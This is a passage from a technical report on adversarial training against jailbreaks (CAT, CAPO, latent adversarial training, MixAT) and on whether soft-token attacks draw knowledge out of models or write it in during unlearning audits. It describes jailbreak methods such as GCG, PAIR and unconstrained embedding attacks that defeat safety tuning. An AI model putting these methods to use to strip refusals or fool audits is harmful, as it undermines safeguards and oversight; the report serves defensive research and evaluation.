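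1. The trainer draws a batch of 64 examples, of which 8 are harmful requests and 56 are ordinary conversations. Each harmful request comes with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always the same short apology and refusal.
2. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps on the embeddings of each harmful request to make ŷ more likely, staying within the radius ε.
3. With those changes in place, the trainer computes a toward loss, −log p(y | x + δ*), and an away loss, log p(ŷ | x + δ*). Lowering the first makes the refusal more likely, and lowering the second makes the harmful answer less likely.
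4. On the ordinary conversations, which nobody has perturbed, the trainer computes a utility loss, the usual cross-entropy of the correct reply.
5. The trainer adds half the toward loss, half the away loss and the whole utility loss, updates the matrices, and discards the attack. The next batch gets a new attack on the updated model.

Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer a probability of 0.6. The toward loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and the away loss is ln 0.6 = −0.51. Further training might change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.004, and the losses to 0.36 and −5.52.

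The away loss can fall indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. In early experiments, this loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore almost switches off the toward loss below 0.5 and the away loss below −5 (−7.5 for Llama 2). In the example, both losses are below their cut-offs, so the harmful request now has almost no effect on the update.

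A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Its loss is

h = log[ p_θ(y | x + δ*) / p_0(y | x) ] − log[ p_θ(ŷ | x + δ*) / p_0(ŷ | x) ]

L_CAPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where p_0 is the original model's probability for the unperturbed request. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero at h = 2. If the original model found the refusal ten times as likely as the harmful answer, the new model should find it 10 · e² ≈ 74 times as likely, even under attack. A larger preference raises the loss again, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point. Applying the attack to the original model too made training unstable.

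### Results against text attacks

The experiments used five chat models, Gemma with 2 billion weights, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion, and Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2 with 7 billion each. The radius was 0.1 of the average embedding length for the two smaller models, 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for the other two. (An appendix gives 0.3 for CAT on the smaller models, so their radius is uncertain.)

The models were tested on 40 HarmBench requests with three text attacks: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so differences of a few points mean little. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, the MT-Bench score out of 10, and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

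| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 | 100 |
| Gemma | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.64 | 100 |
| Gemma | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.39 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.53 | 90 |
| Mistral | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.74 | 100 |
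| Mistral | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.81 | 100 |
| Zephyr | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.28 | 100 |
| Zephyr | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.51 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.74 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.27 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.04 | 95 |

The source's table labels the Zephyr row "CAPO", but its text gives the same PAIR figure for CAT. The table also gives 99 per cent for harmless requests in that row, which is impossible with 40 requests, so the 97.5 per cent figure comes from a chart.

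GCG became much less successful on every model. But CAT did not reduce the success of PAIR, which rewords the request, on Phi-3-mini, and reduced it only a little on Mistral. A chart in the published version of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* shows that CAPO cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral to 7.5 per cent, but the model then answered only about 64 per cent of the harmless requests.

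PAIR results also vary widely between studies. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) retested the released Zephyr models, also on 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 42.5 per cent against CAT and 7.5 per cent against R2D2, whereas the table above gives 10 and 60 per cent. The two studies rank the defences in opposite order, so neither is good evidence that one defence is better against PAIR.

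### What the training costs

A whole training run takes 165,632,000 forward and backward passes with R2D2 and 552,960 with CAPO, which gives the headline 299-fold saving in computation. CAT needs only 234,000 passes, about 708 times fewer than R2D2. Most of the difference comes from the attack, since one GCG attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 passes and one continuous attack takes 20. The rest comes from training on fewer harmful examples.

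The number of passes is a poor guide to the cost of training, however. Dékány and colleagues list 128 GPU-hours ($192) for R2D2 and about 13 GPU-hours ($20) for CAT on the same model. This roughly tenfold saving is still large enough to matter to a small research group.

The attack used in training can take even less compute. With a single step of size ε instead of the ten steps, CAPO on Gemma cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points in the table.

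Lost usefulness is a more serious drawback. In the main results, CAT and CAPO lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than 4 points. But testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the fixed text that chat software puts around a request, and these models refuse mainly when the template is used. With the template, the original Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308.

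The wording of the training data matters too. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse commands in general. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. It also gave harmful answers 12.5 per cent of the time when harmful requests were rephrased as polite questions.

Later measurements show larger losses. Dékány and colleagues used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful. The original Zephyr answered 98.8 per cent of them and the CAT version 50.8 per cent. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) used a language model to compare answers with those of an older reference model. CAT lowered Mistral's win rate from 91 to 16 per cent, where 50 per cent means equal quality. A user would notice that drop at once, but it barely shows up in MMLU scores.

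### Why small changes help against text

These results are surprising because the text attacks lie far outside the region that CAT trains on. Almost no typed prompt other than the original lies within a radius of 5 or 10 per cent, and GCG adds new tokens while leaving the original ones unchanged.

The perturbations must contribute to the improvement, because extra training on refusals doesn't explain it by itself. When the researchers trained with the CAPO loss but left out the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini.

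A plausible explanation is that different attacks disturb the later layers in similar ways. If a small change to the embeddings and a long suffix both weaken the model's internal response to a harmful request, training that strengthens the response against one will help against the other. This would also fit the weaker results against PAIR. Rewording can hide a request's purpose, so a model trained to refuse the plain request under slight disturbance may not refuse the reworded one.

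But the models also became more cautious in general, as their XSTest results show. As with circuit breaking, some of the apparent improvement probably comes from this caution.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* also reports a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resist the continuous attack and how well they resist GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation over only four points, and the chart shows versions trained with different radii. The result is good evidence that a larger radius improved both kinds of resistance in this model, but much weaker evidence that one measure can predict the other across unrelated models.

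### A theory from linear transformers

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical account of the transfer. They study a much simpler task, in which a prompt contains N solved examples and one unsolved query. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query is 4, the model should answer 12, because each answer is three times the input. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

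Their model is a single attention layer without softmax, preceded by a matrix W that turns each input into an embedding. During training, the attacker may move every embedded example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. The two attacks stand for CAT's perturbations and for a text suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under the second attack is at most

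O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ_i are the singular values of W, and σ_min is the smallest of them. They are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius lowers the bound. Training against changes in the embeddings can therefore protect against changes to the inputs, at least in this setting.

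A radius ε well below σ_min leaves the bound almost unchanged, because ε appears as a fourth power. For example, with two singular values both equal to 1, the fraction is 2 at ε = 0, 1.9998 at ε = 0.1, and 1 at ε = 1. The singular values also depend on training, so a different radius may change them too. And a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

The bound also gets worse when the singular values are very unequal. At ε = 0.5, two values of 1 give a fraction of 1.9, while values of 3 and 0.1 give about 1,294. Fu and Wang therefore add the penalty β · Σ (σ_i − σ̄)² to CAT and call the result ER-CAT. Here σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix, and β is a weight unrelated to the one in CAPO.

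They compared ER-CAT with CAT on six models, using six text attacks and 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna, ER-CAT raised the win rate from 37 to 65 per cent, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8 to 16 per cent. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6 to 15.6 per cent with little change in the win rate. Llama 3.1 did worse. Its win rate fell from 45.7 to 29.7 per cent, and two of the six attacks barely improved while another became twice as successful.

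The penalty may not have caused the improvements. ER-CAT also gave the safety losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and this lower weight could by itself make a model more helpful and easier to attack. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 produced no steady trend. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser hides the effect by rescaling the gradients. A run with a safety weight of 0.1 and β = 0 would test whether the lower weight alone explains the improvements.

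The theory leaves out most of what makes a chat model hard to secure. It covers a one-layer model that predicts a number and has no requests to refuse, and an attacker who wants a large error rather than a chosen answer. The proof assumes that the weights start from a particular point and that training minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. The guarantee also depends on ρ, the limit on the attacker at test time. The guaranteed bound grows without limit as ρ does, so it offers no protection against an attacker with no limit.

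### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same min-max idea to hidden activations. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues used an untargeted form, in which the attack only pushes the model away from the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer. They expected training against this attack to remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, because hidden layers represent a request more abstractly than embeddings do.

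Their attack perturbs four layers at once (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the Llama 2 experiments), each with its own ℓ2 limit. It changes only the positions of the prompt, not those of the answer. For the jailbreak tests, they combined it with attacks on the embeddings. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
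|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplied opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based text search, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Plain refusal training accounts for much of the improvement against every attack except PAIR. Readers also can't tell from the table how much the latent attacks add to the embedding attacks, because the Llama 3 experiment used both together. Sheshadri and colleagues say that in some cases most of the answers their judge counted as successful attacks may have been harmless, so the true success rates could be lower.

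The model still answered 99.8 per cent of its developers' own harmless requests, but Dékány and colleagues found that the released Llama 3 model answered only 63.6 per cent of XSTest. At least one of their seven text attacks broke the released model on 40 per cent of the harmful requests, and broke a version they retrained from the public code on 67.5 per cent.

### Rewording the request first

Training against small perturbations protects poorly against reworded requests, so Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, also rewords requests during training. A language model paraphrases the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the continuous attack then perturbs the paraphrase within a small ball. About half of the batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests. The training therefore covers small balls around many different wordings.

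They count a request as broken if any of the seven attacks succeeds on it. The table gives this rate in per cent.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |

The text of the paper gives 12.5 per cent for MixAT on Zephyr. Whichever figure is right, combining paraphrases and perturbations worked far better than using either alone. It also worked better than using them in separate batches, which left models open to attack on 22.5 per cent of requests for Zephyr and 37.5 per cent for Llama 3. So perturbing the paraphrases themselves seems to help.

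The attacks also have to be recomputed as the model changes during training. When the researchers instead computed them all in advance on the original model, the rate rose from 12.5 to 25 per cent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 per cent on Llama 3.

MixAT is still weakest against GCG, which succeeded on 22.5 per cent of requests to Llama 3. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix reduced this to 2.5 per cent but made training about eight times as expensive. The models also refuse too many harmless requests. MixAT versions of Llama 3 and the two Qwen models answered between 40 and 47 per cent of those in XSTest, while the original models answered at least 98 per cent.

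### Removing the limit

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports the test most relevant to this report in an appendix. Within the training radius, the trained models resisted the continuous attack better than the original ones. With no limit on the attack's size, its loss went to zero for every model, below the level at which every harmful request got an answer that opened by agreeing. The test measured the loss and how the answers opened, but not how harmful the full answers were, so it doesn't give a success rate comparable to those for text attacks.

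The researchers ran this test to check the attack. If an attacker with no limit had also failed, the likely cause would have been gradient masking, and the good results inside the ball would have been suspect. The unlimited attack succeeded, which shows that the gradients can still guide an attack, but ten steps may still be too few to find the worst point inside the ball.

The comparisons above tested ER-CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT only with text attacks, so they can't show that these methods are robust to unconstrained continuous attacks. Such attacks broke CAT and CAPO, and it is reasonable to expect that they would break these methods too.

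Training with a much larger radius would not solve the problem. Once the radius exceeds the distance between tokens, the attacker can turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of a harmless request of the same length. Training would then teach the model to refuse the harmless request too. With no limit on the radius, the model would learn to give the same safe answer to every possible prompt, which would make it useless.

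The experiments show the beginning of this trade-off. The researchers trained seven versions of Gemma with different radii and values of β, and found that a larger radius generally made the model harder to attack but less useful. The version that best resisted GCG scored zero on MMLU. An appendix describes the opposite trend, apparently by mistake.

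## Whether the attack draws information out or puts it in

When an attack with no size limit gets an answer from a model, the attack may only have drawn out information the model learned in training, or the optimisation may have written the answer's information into the attacked vectors, which the model then merely turned back into text.

Suppose an attacker asks a model for a stranger's four-digit PIN, chooses 4071 as the target answer, and optimises a soft token until the model outputs it. The same method would have produced 4072 if the attacker had chosen that instead, so the output is no evidence that the model contains the PIN.

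How often this problem arises depends on how much text a few vectors can encode. The existence proofs don't establish that amount for a trained model that generates from its own earlier output, but several experiments have measured it.

### How many tokens a vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, used random tokens for both the prompt and the target. He added an unconstrained perturbation to the vectors at the first *a* positions, just after the embedding layer, and optimised it for 300 steps. The attack succeeded if each target token became the model's most likely next token. A model can't have memorised a random target, and one random token gives no clue to the next, so the information in the output has to come from the perturbed vectors.

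For each a, Fort estimated the target length t_max at which the success rate fell to 50 per cent. It grew in proportion to the number of attacked positions:

t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of tokens that one attacked position can dictate. Fort derives it by counting bits:

1. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log2 V bits, so dictating κ tokens takes κ · log2 V bits.
2. A vector of d numbers, stored with p bits each, gives the attacker dp bits.
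3. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then χ · κ · log2 V = dp.

Solving for κ gives

κ = dp / (χ · log2 V)

The smallest Pythia model has d = 512 and p = 16, so the attacker controls 8,192 bits per position. (One line of the paper gives 2^2048 possible vectors, which should be 2^8192.) With V = 50,000, log2 V is about 15.6, so χ = 22 gives κ = 8,192 / (22 · 15.6) ≈ 24 tokens.

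Fort measured 24.2, but this match doesn't test the formula, because he calculated χ from the same measurement. The testable prediction is that χ stays roughly constant, so κ grows in proportion to d. The table shows how well that holds.

| Model | Weights | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
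| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of weights grows fortyfold. The paper's abstract gives a range of 16 to 25 for "different language models", but the three models outside that family fall outside this range. Vector width alone doesn't determine how much a vector can control, since κ ranges from 43 to 128 across three of the models with the same width, 2,048.

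χ also depends on the search. A better optimiser might dictate more tokens with the same vector, which would lower χ, so the figures are the cost of this particular attack and not a fixed property of each model. And counting all 16 bits of every number probably overstates what the attacker really controls, since a model may not respond to the smallest changes.

If the same vectors must produce a different text after each of n prompts, the prompts share the capacity, and t_max falls to κa/n. Fort confirmed this for up to eight prompts. The vectors can also control text far from the attacked position. In the smallest Pythia model, putting 100 other tokens between that position and the target made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight target tokens.

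### Packing a long text into one vector

Newer models can reproduce much more text from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put a free vector in front of a text and, with the model's weights frozen, optimised the vector until the model predicted the text. They used extracts from books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and strings of random words.

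They also separated the vector's contribution from the model's. Let H(text) be the total surprise of a text in bits, so that a token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. The information gain is the surprise that the vector removes:

C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

| Model | Longest book extract, tokens | Longest random text, tokens | Gain on books, bits | Gain on random text, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
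| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a book extract twice as long as a random text, yet the vector supplied about the same number of bits in both cases. The extra length came from the model, which can predict much of ordinary English without the vector.

The lengths are slightly overstated. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted over 99 per cent of its tokens correctly, which allows up to 15 errors in 1,568 tokens. The model also received the correct preceding tokens for each prediction, whereas in free generation an early error could cause further errors.

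Still, the capacity is roughly what Fort found. For random words, the models Kuratov and colleagues tested needed between about 14 and 30 bits of vector for each bit of text. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that models with at least 8 billion weights can reconstruct a text from one optimised embedding. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), the capacity of a single embedding rose with the depth and width of the frozen model, so an attack can probably insert even more text into larger models.

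The book extracts were very likely in the training data of several of these models, while the fan fiction was published too late to be included. The longest text that one vector could reproduce was the same length for both in Llama-3.1-8B, and almost the same in the other models. So in an audit, how easily a vector reproduces a text is a poor sign of whether the model was trained on that text.

### Recovering forgotten facts

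Developers use unlearning to remove specified information, such as someone's private data, from a trained model. An auditor then has to find out whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped revealing it when asked directly.

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues used their embedding attack for this on models including a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Hagrid's giant spider, and a program checked the model's answers for the right keyword. For each question, GPT-4 also wrote an affirmative opening to the reply, which the attack used as its target and which didn't give away the answer.

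They generated an answer after each of the attack's 100 steps and counted a question as answered if any of these answers was right. Some versions of the attack also read text out of the intermediate layers, which gave more tries at each step.

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5 |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8 |
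| Unlearned model, best attack, last layer only | 25.5 |
| Unlearned model, best attack, all layers | 30.9 |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with sampling | 38.2 |

The original model had only one try per question, so the last figure doesn't mean that the unlearned model knew more. With 100 tries, the original would presumably have scored above 34.5 per cent too.

The researchers also optimised one vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. With this vector, the model answered 28.6 per cent of the unseen questions correctly, or 23.8 per cent using only the last layer.

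Their other test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know the answers only if it was trained on them. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the whole set, then used two unlearning methods to try to remove 1 per cent of it from the model. For every question, the attack's target was "Sure, the answer is". They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Without an attack, the scores were 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods, and the attacks raised them to between 0.49 and 0.54.

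This second result is harder to interpret. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Kuwait City" and the model answers "The author was born in Lima", five of the seven words in the correct answer appear, for a score of 0.71, but the fact is wrong. The attack's score is also the best among many answers. The score of a model that had never seen TOFU might therefore also improve under attack, because the model produces sentences of the right kind. The study didn't test such a model.

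### The same question for a model that never saw the facts

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did test such a model, but with a different attack. They appended soft tokens to each question and optimised them until the model produced the complete correct answer. If 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The idea was that an answer the model had really forgotten should take more soft tokens to produce.

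The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed for TOFU.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The attack produced the answers from every model, including those that could not have learned them. Llama 2 is the safer comparison, because Llama 3 came out after TOFU and could have been trained on it. When Chen and colleagues allowed the search 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The averages of about three tokens therefore reflect how quickly the search succeeded rather than the minimum number of tokens needed.

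Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models of the same type, but this is limited evidence that the models are equal. The comparison closest to significance was between 2.95 and 3.40 soft tokens on Llama 2, with a p-value of 0.509. Given the reported spread, that p-value corresponds to only about 46 independent observations per model, and the same gap would be significant with about 400. A larger test might well find that trained models need slightly fewer soft tokens. But such a gap would not help decide whether a model had forgotten a given fact, because the counts vary too much from question to question, with standard deviations above 3.

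Counting bits shows why this measure is so insensitive. For a 40-token answer, for example, the attacker would have to supply 120 bits if the model has never seen the answer and gives each token a probability of 1/8, but only 40 bits if the model has learned it and gives each token a probability of 1/2. A single soft token can carry far more than 120 bits, so one is enough for either model.

Chen and colleagues showed this capacity with random strings. They drew characters from a set of 94 symbols and optimised soft tokens without a preceding question. One soft token could make the model output a 150-character string, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten could make it output more than 400 characters. (They write 150 random "tokens" in their list of contributions, but the experiment used characters.) Each character carries log2 94 = 6.55 bits, so the 150-character string carries 983 bits.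 A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, about 67 times as many.

That is well short of what a vector can carry, since Kuratov and colleagues got more than 4,500 bits into one vector of the same width. However, some searches failed and had to restart from a different point, up to ten times for a single string, and the researchers lacked the computing power to try longer strings.

They also looked for signs of prior knowledge in the optimised vectors themselves. They trained a classifier to tell vectors optimised on a model that had never seen TOFU from those optimised on a model trained on it. The classifier learned its training examples but couldn't reliably classify vectors from unlearned models. A result in *Progressive Cramming* may explain why. Separate searches for the same text ended at vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. If so many different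 vectors can produce the same text, the one a search finds may depend more on its starting point than on what the model knows.

An auditor who optimises for the exact answer can expect to get that answer from any model, even one that never learned it.

### An opening and a complete answer

Chen and colleagues present their result as a criticism of soft token audits in general, including the one by Schwinn and colleagues. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, repeats the criticism and describes soft token attacks as optimising for the correct answer. But only Chen and colleagues did that, whereas Schwinn and colleagues optimised for an opening that doesn't contain the answer.

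The 2024 attack calculates its vectors from the model's weights, the question and the opening. If neither the question nor the opening contains the name of Hagrid's spider, the optimisation can write that name into the vectors only by getting it from the model. The 2025 attack, by contrast, uses the name in its loss at every step.

The test on unseen questions also supports the earlier study. A vector optimised on openings for other questions worked nearly as well on a new question, although it had been optimised without even the opening for that question. Adding vectors also made the universal attack less successful, whereas it should have helped if the vectors had been carrying the answers, because more vectors have more capacity. Going from one vector to twenty lowered the success rate from 30.9 to 25.5 per cent, and from 25.5 to 16.4 per cent with only the last layer. Schwinn and colleagues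 attribute the drop to overfitting the target.

Chen and colleagues provide some independent support. While exploring the same Harry Potter model, they got it to output all the supposedly forgotten information by using a chat format and rewording the questions by hand, without an optimised vector. So at least in this case, the model had plainly kept the information.

The criticism does expose two weaknesses in the 2024 study. First, the study didn't test a model that had never learned the facts, so it can't show how high the scores would have been without any knowledge of them. Such a model would be hard to find for Harry Potter, but the original Llama 2 would have worked for TOFU. Second, the study supplied the opening itself, as it did with the harmful requests. An opening that ends just before a name strongly hints that a name should follow, and the results don't show how much the vectors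 added to that hint.

### What repeated tries add

Repeated tries are another way for information to get in. If a program checks 100 answers against the correct one and keeps any match, some of the information in the result comes from the check. With enough tries, someone could get the stranger's PIN from a random number generator this way.

Choosing one answer out of 100 adds at most log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. That is more than enough for a yes-or-no question, which needs one bit, or a question with four options, which needs two, but much too little for an unusual name that is no more likely under the model than thousands of others. Reading answers from all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B raises the number of tries to 3,200 and the limit to 11.6 bits, so the version of the attack with the highest score also gave the most chances for a lucky guess.

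The sampling results of Schwinn and colleagues don't look like blind guessing, though. On average, 3.6 per cent of samples were right. If every question had been equally easy to guess, 100 samples would have found the answer to 97 per cent of the questions, but they found it for only 27.8 per cent. The correct answers must therefore have been concentrated on those questions, where about 13 per cent of samples were right. For questions about particular names in a novel, this suggests the model still held some of the answers. Easy questions may explain part of the effect, and the researchers chose the sampling temperature that worked best on these same questions, which slightly inflates the result.

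This is also the best argument that the Harry Potter facts had survived unlearning, because sampling uses no optimised vectors and can't insert anything beyond those 6.6 bits. But it makes the embedding attack look less impressive, since plain sampling answered slightly more questions than the best attack on the last layer. The attack's advantage was on a single try, where 9.7 per cent of answers were right once it had triggered the agreeing opening.

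More tries don't always recover more answers. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) sampled up to 64 answers per question from models protected by its own unlearning method. Sixty-four tries recovered 0.25 per cent of the forgotten answers from a DeepSeek model and none from a Gemma model, so lucky guesses alone recover almost nothing on those questions. But a low score under sampling doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a stronger attack might find it.

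Nobody can say how much of the TOFU scores came from luck. ROUGE-1 gives partial credit, so the best of 100 wrong answers will usually score higher than a single wrong answer.

### Text prompts can carry answers too

An auditor could try to avoid the problem by using only text, which holds far less information than a vector. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, but could control 24 output tokens with a single unconstrained vector.

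Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that even a text prompt can hold enough information to supply the answers itself. In an earlier audit they examine, an optimised 100-token prompt brought an unlearned model to nearly 55 per cent on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. Each question has four options, so each answer takes two bits, and the right answers to 55 per cent of the questions take about 1,300 · 2 · 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all those answers.

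The calculation shows only what a prompt could hold. The optimisation used fewer than ten of the questions, so it's hard to see how this prompt could contain the answers to the other 1,290. The calculation also assumes that text controls a model's output far more efficiently than it does. Fort's small model needed 8.3 bits of text to control one bit of output, and at that rate a 100-token prompt would control only about 180 bits. On the other hand, 1,430 bits overestimates what the answers require, because guessing alone gets a quarter of them right.

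Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a prompt on this model using seven of the questions. When they put the prompt in front of the questions for the ordinary version of the model, which had not memorised the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

They take this as evidence that the prompt added knowledge to the model, but it may instead have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions using biology it already knew. One of their own results suggests this. On an unlearned model, such a prompt gave 53.9 per cent accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four option letters, but only 26.3 per cent when the model had to write out its answer. A prompt that had restored or supplied the facts should have helped with both. Either way, an auditor can't take a rise in accuracy after optimisation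 as proof that unlearning failed, because accuracy rose just as readily in a model that had unlearned nothing.

Testing on unseen questions is not a complete safeguard either. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about other authors, although facts about one invented author reveal nothing about another. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option. Vectors or prompts optimised for correct answers might pick up these patterns too and raise scores on unseen questions. An attack that aims only at "Sure, the answer is" avoids this problem because it never uses an answer.

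Feng and colleagues recommend that audits state and limit how much information the attacker may inject. For a soft token, the measured capacity of about 4,500 bits is a more useful measure than the 65,536 bits of storage. An auditor can also reduce the information available per question by requiring one vector to serve many questions. With 1,000 questions, the vector has about 4.5 bits for each, which could still encode a multiple-choice answer but not an unfamiliar name.

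They also recommend testing for memorisation by looking for the shortest text prompt that makes the model produce a passage. If the prompt is much shorter than the passage, the model must have supplied much of it. This test doesn't apply directly to soft tokens, because one vector can produce 792 tokens of random words. For soft tokens, it would have to compare bits instead of token counts.

Some audits don't steer the model towards an answer. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much of the forgotten information remains in a model's internal representations. Across models of up to 7 billion weights, its estimates had correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of a second kind of attack. These correlations are moderate, and fine-tuning can teach a model new information, so they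 don't fully validate the measure.

### Removing a refusal and dictating a text

The same distinction applies to attacks on safety tuning. An attacker may remove the model's refusal, so that the model writes its own answer, or may make the model print a harmful text that the attacker wrote. A judge would see harmful output in both cases, but only in the first does the model contribute anything the attacker didn't already have.

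The usual attack aims at a short agreeing opening, so it belongs with attacks that remove refusals. The limited capacity of a vector also supports this view. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single vector on 520 harmful requests, and it worked on most of them with Llama 2. If that vector could carry 1,568 tokens of ordinary text, as in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, it would have about three tokens for each request, while the answers were 100 tokens long. This calculation extends Fort's sharing rule far beyond the eight prompts he tested, but the gap between three and 100 tokens is wide enough that the vector can't have supplied the answers. It also worked on requests it had not been optimised for.

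When an attack optimises for a complete harmful answer, by contrast, the information may come from the attack rather than the model. A model whose developers had removed all dangerous biology from its training data could probably still print a dangerous protocol if the attacker encoded it in a few soft tokens. The random strings of Chen and colleagues show how little of the output needs to be in the model already. Every model, including a safe one, would therefore fail a test that used this kind of attack.

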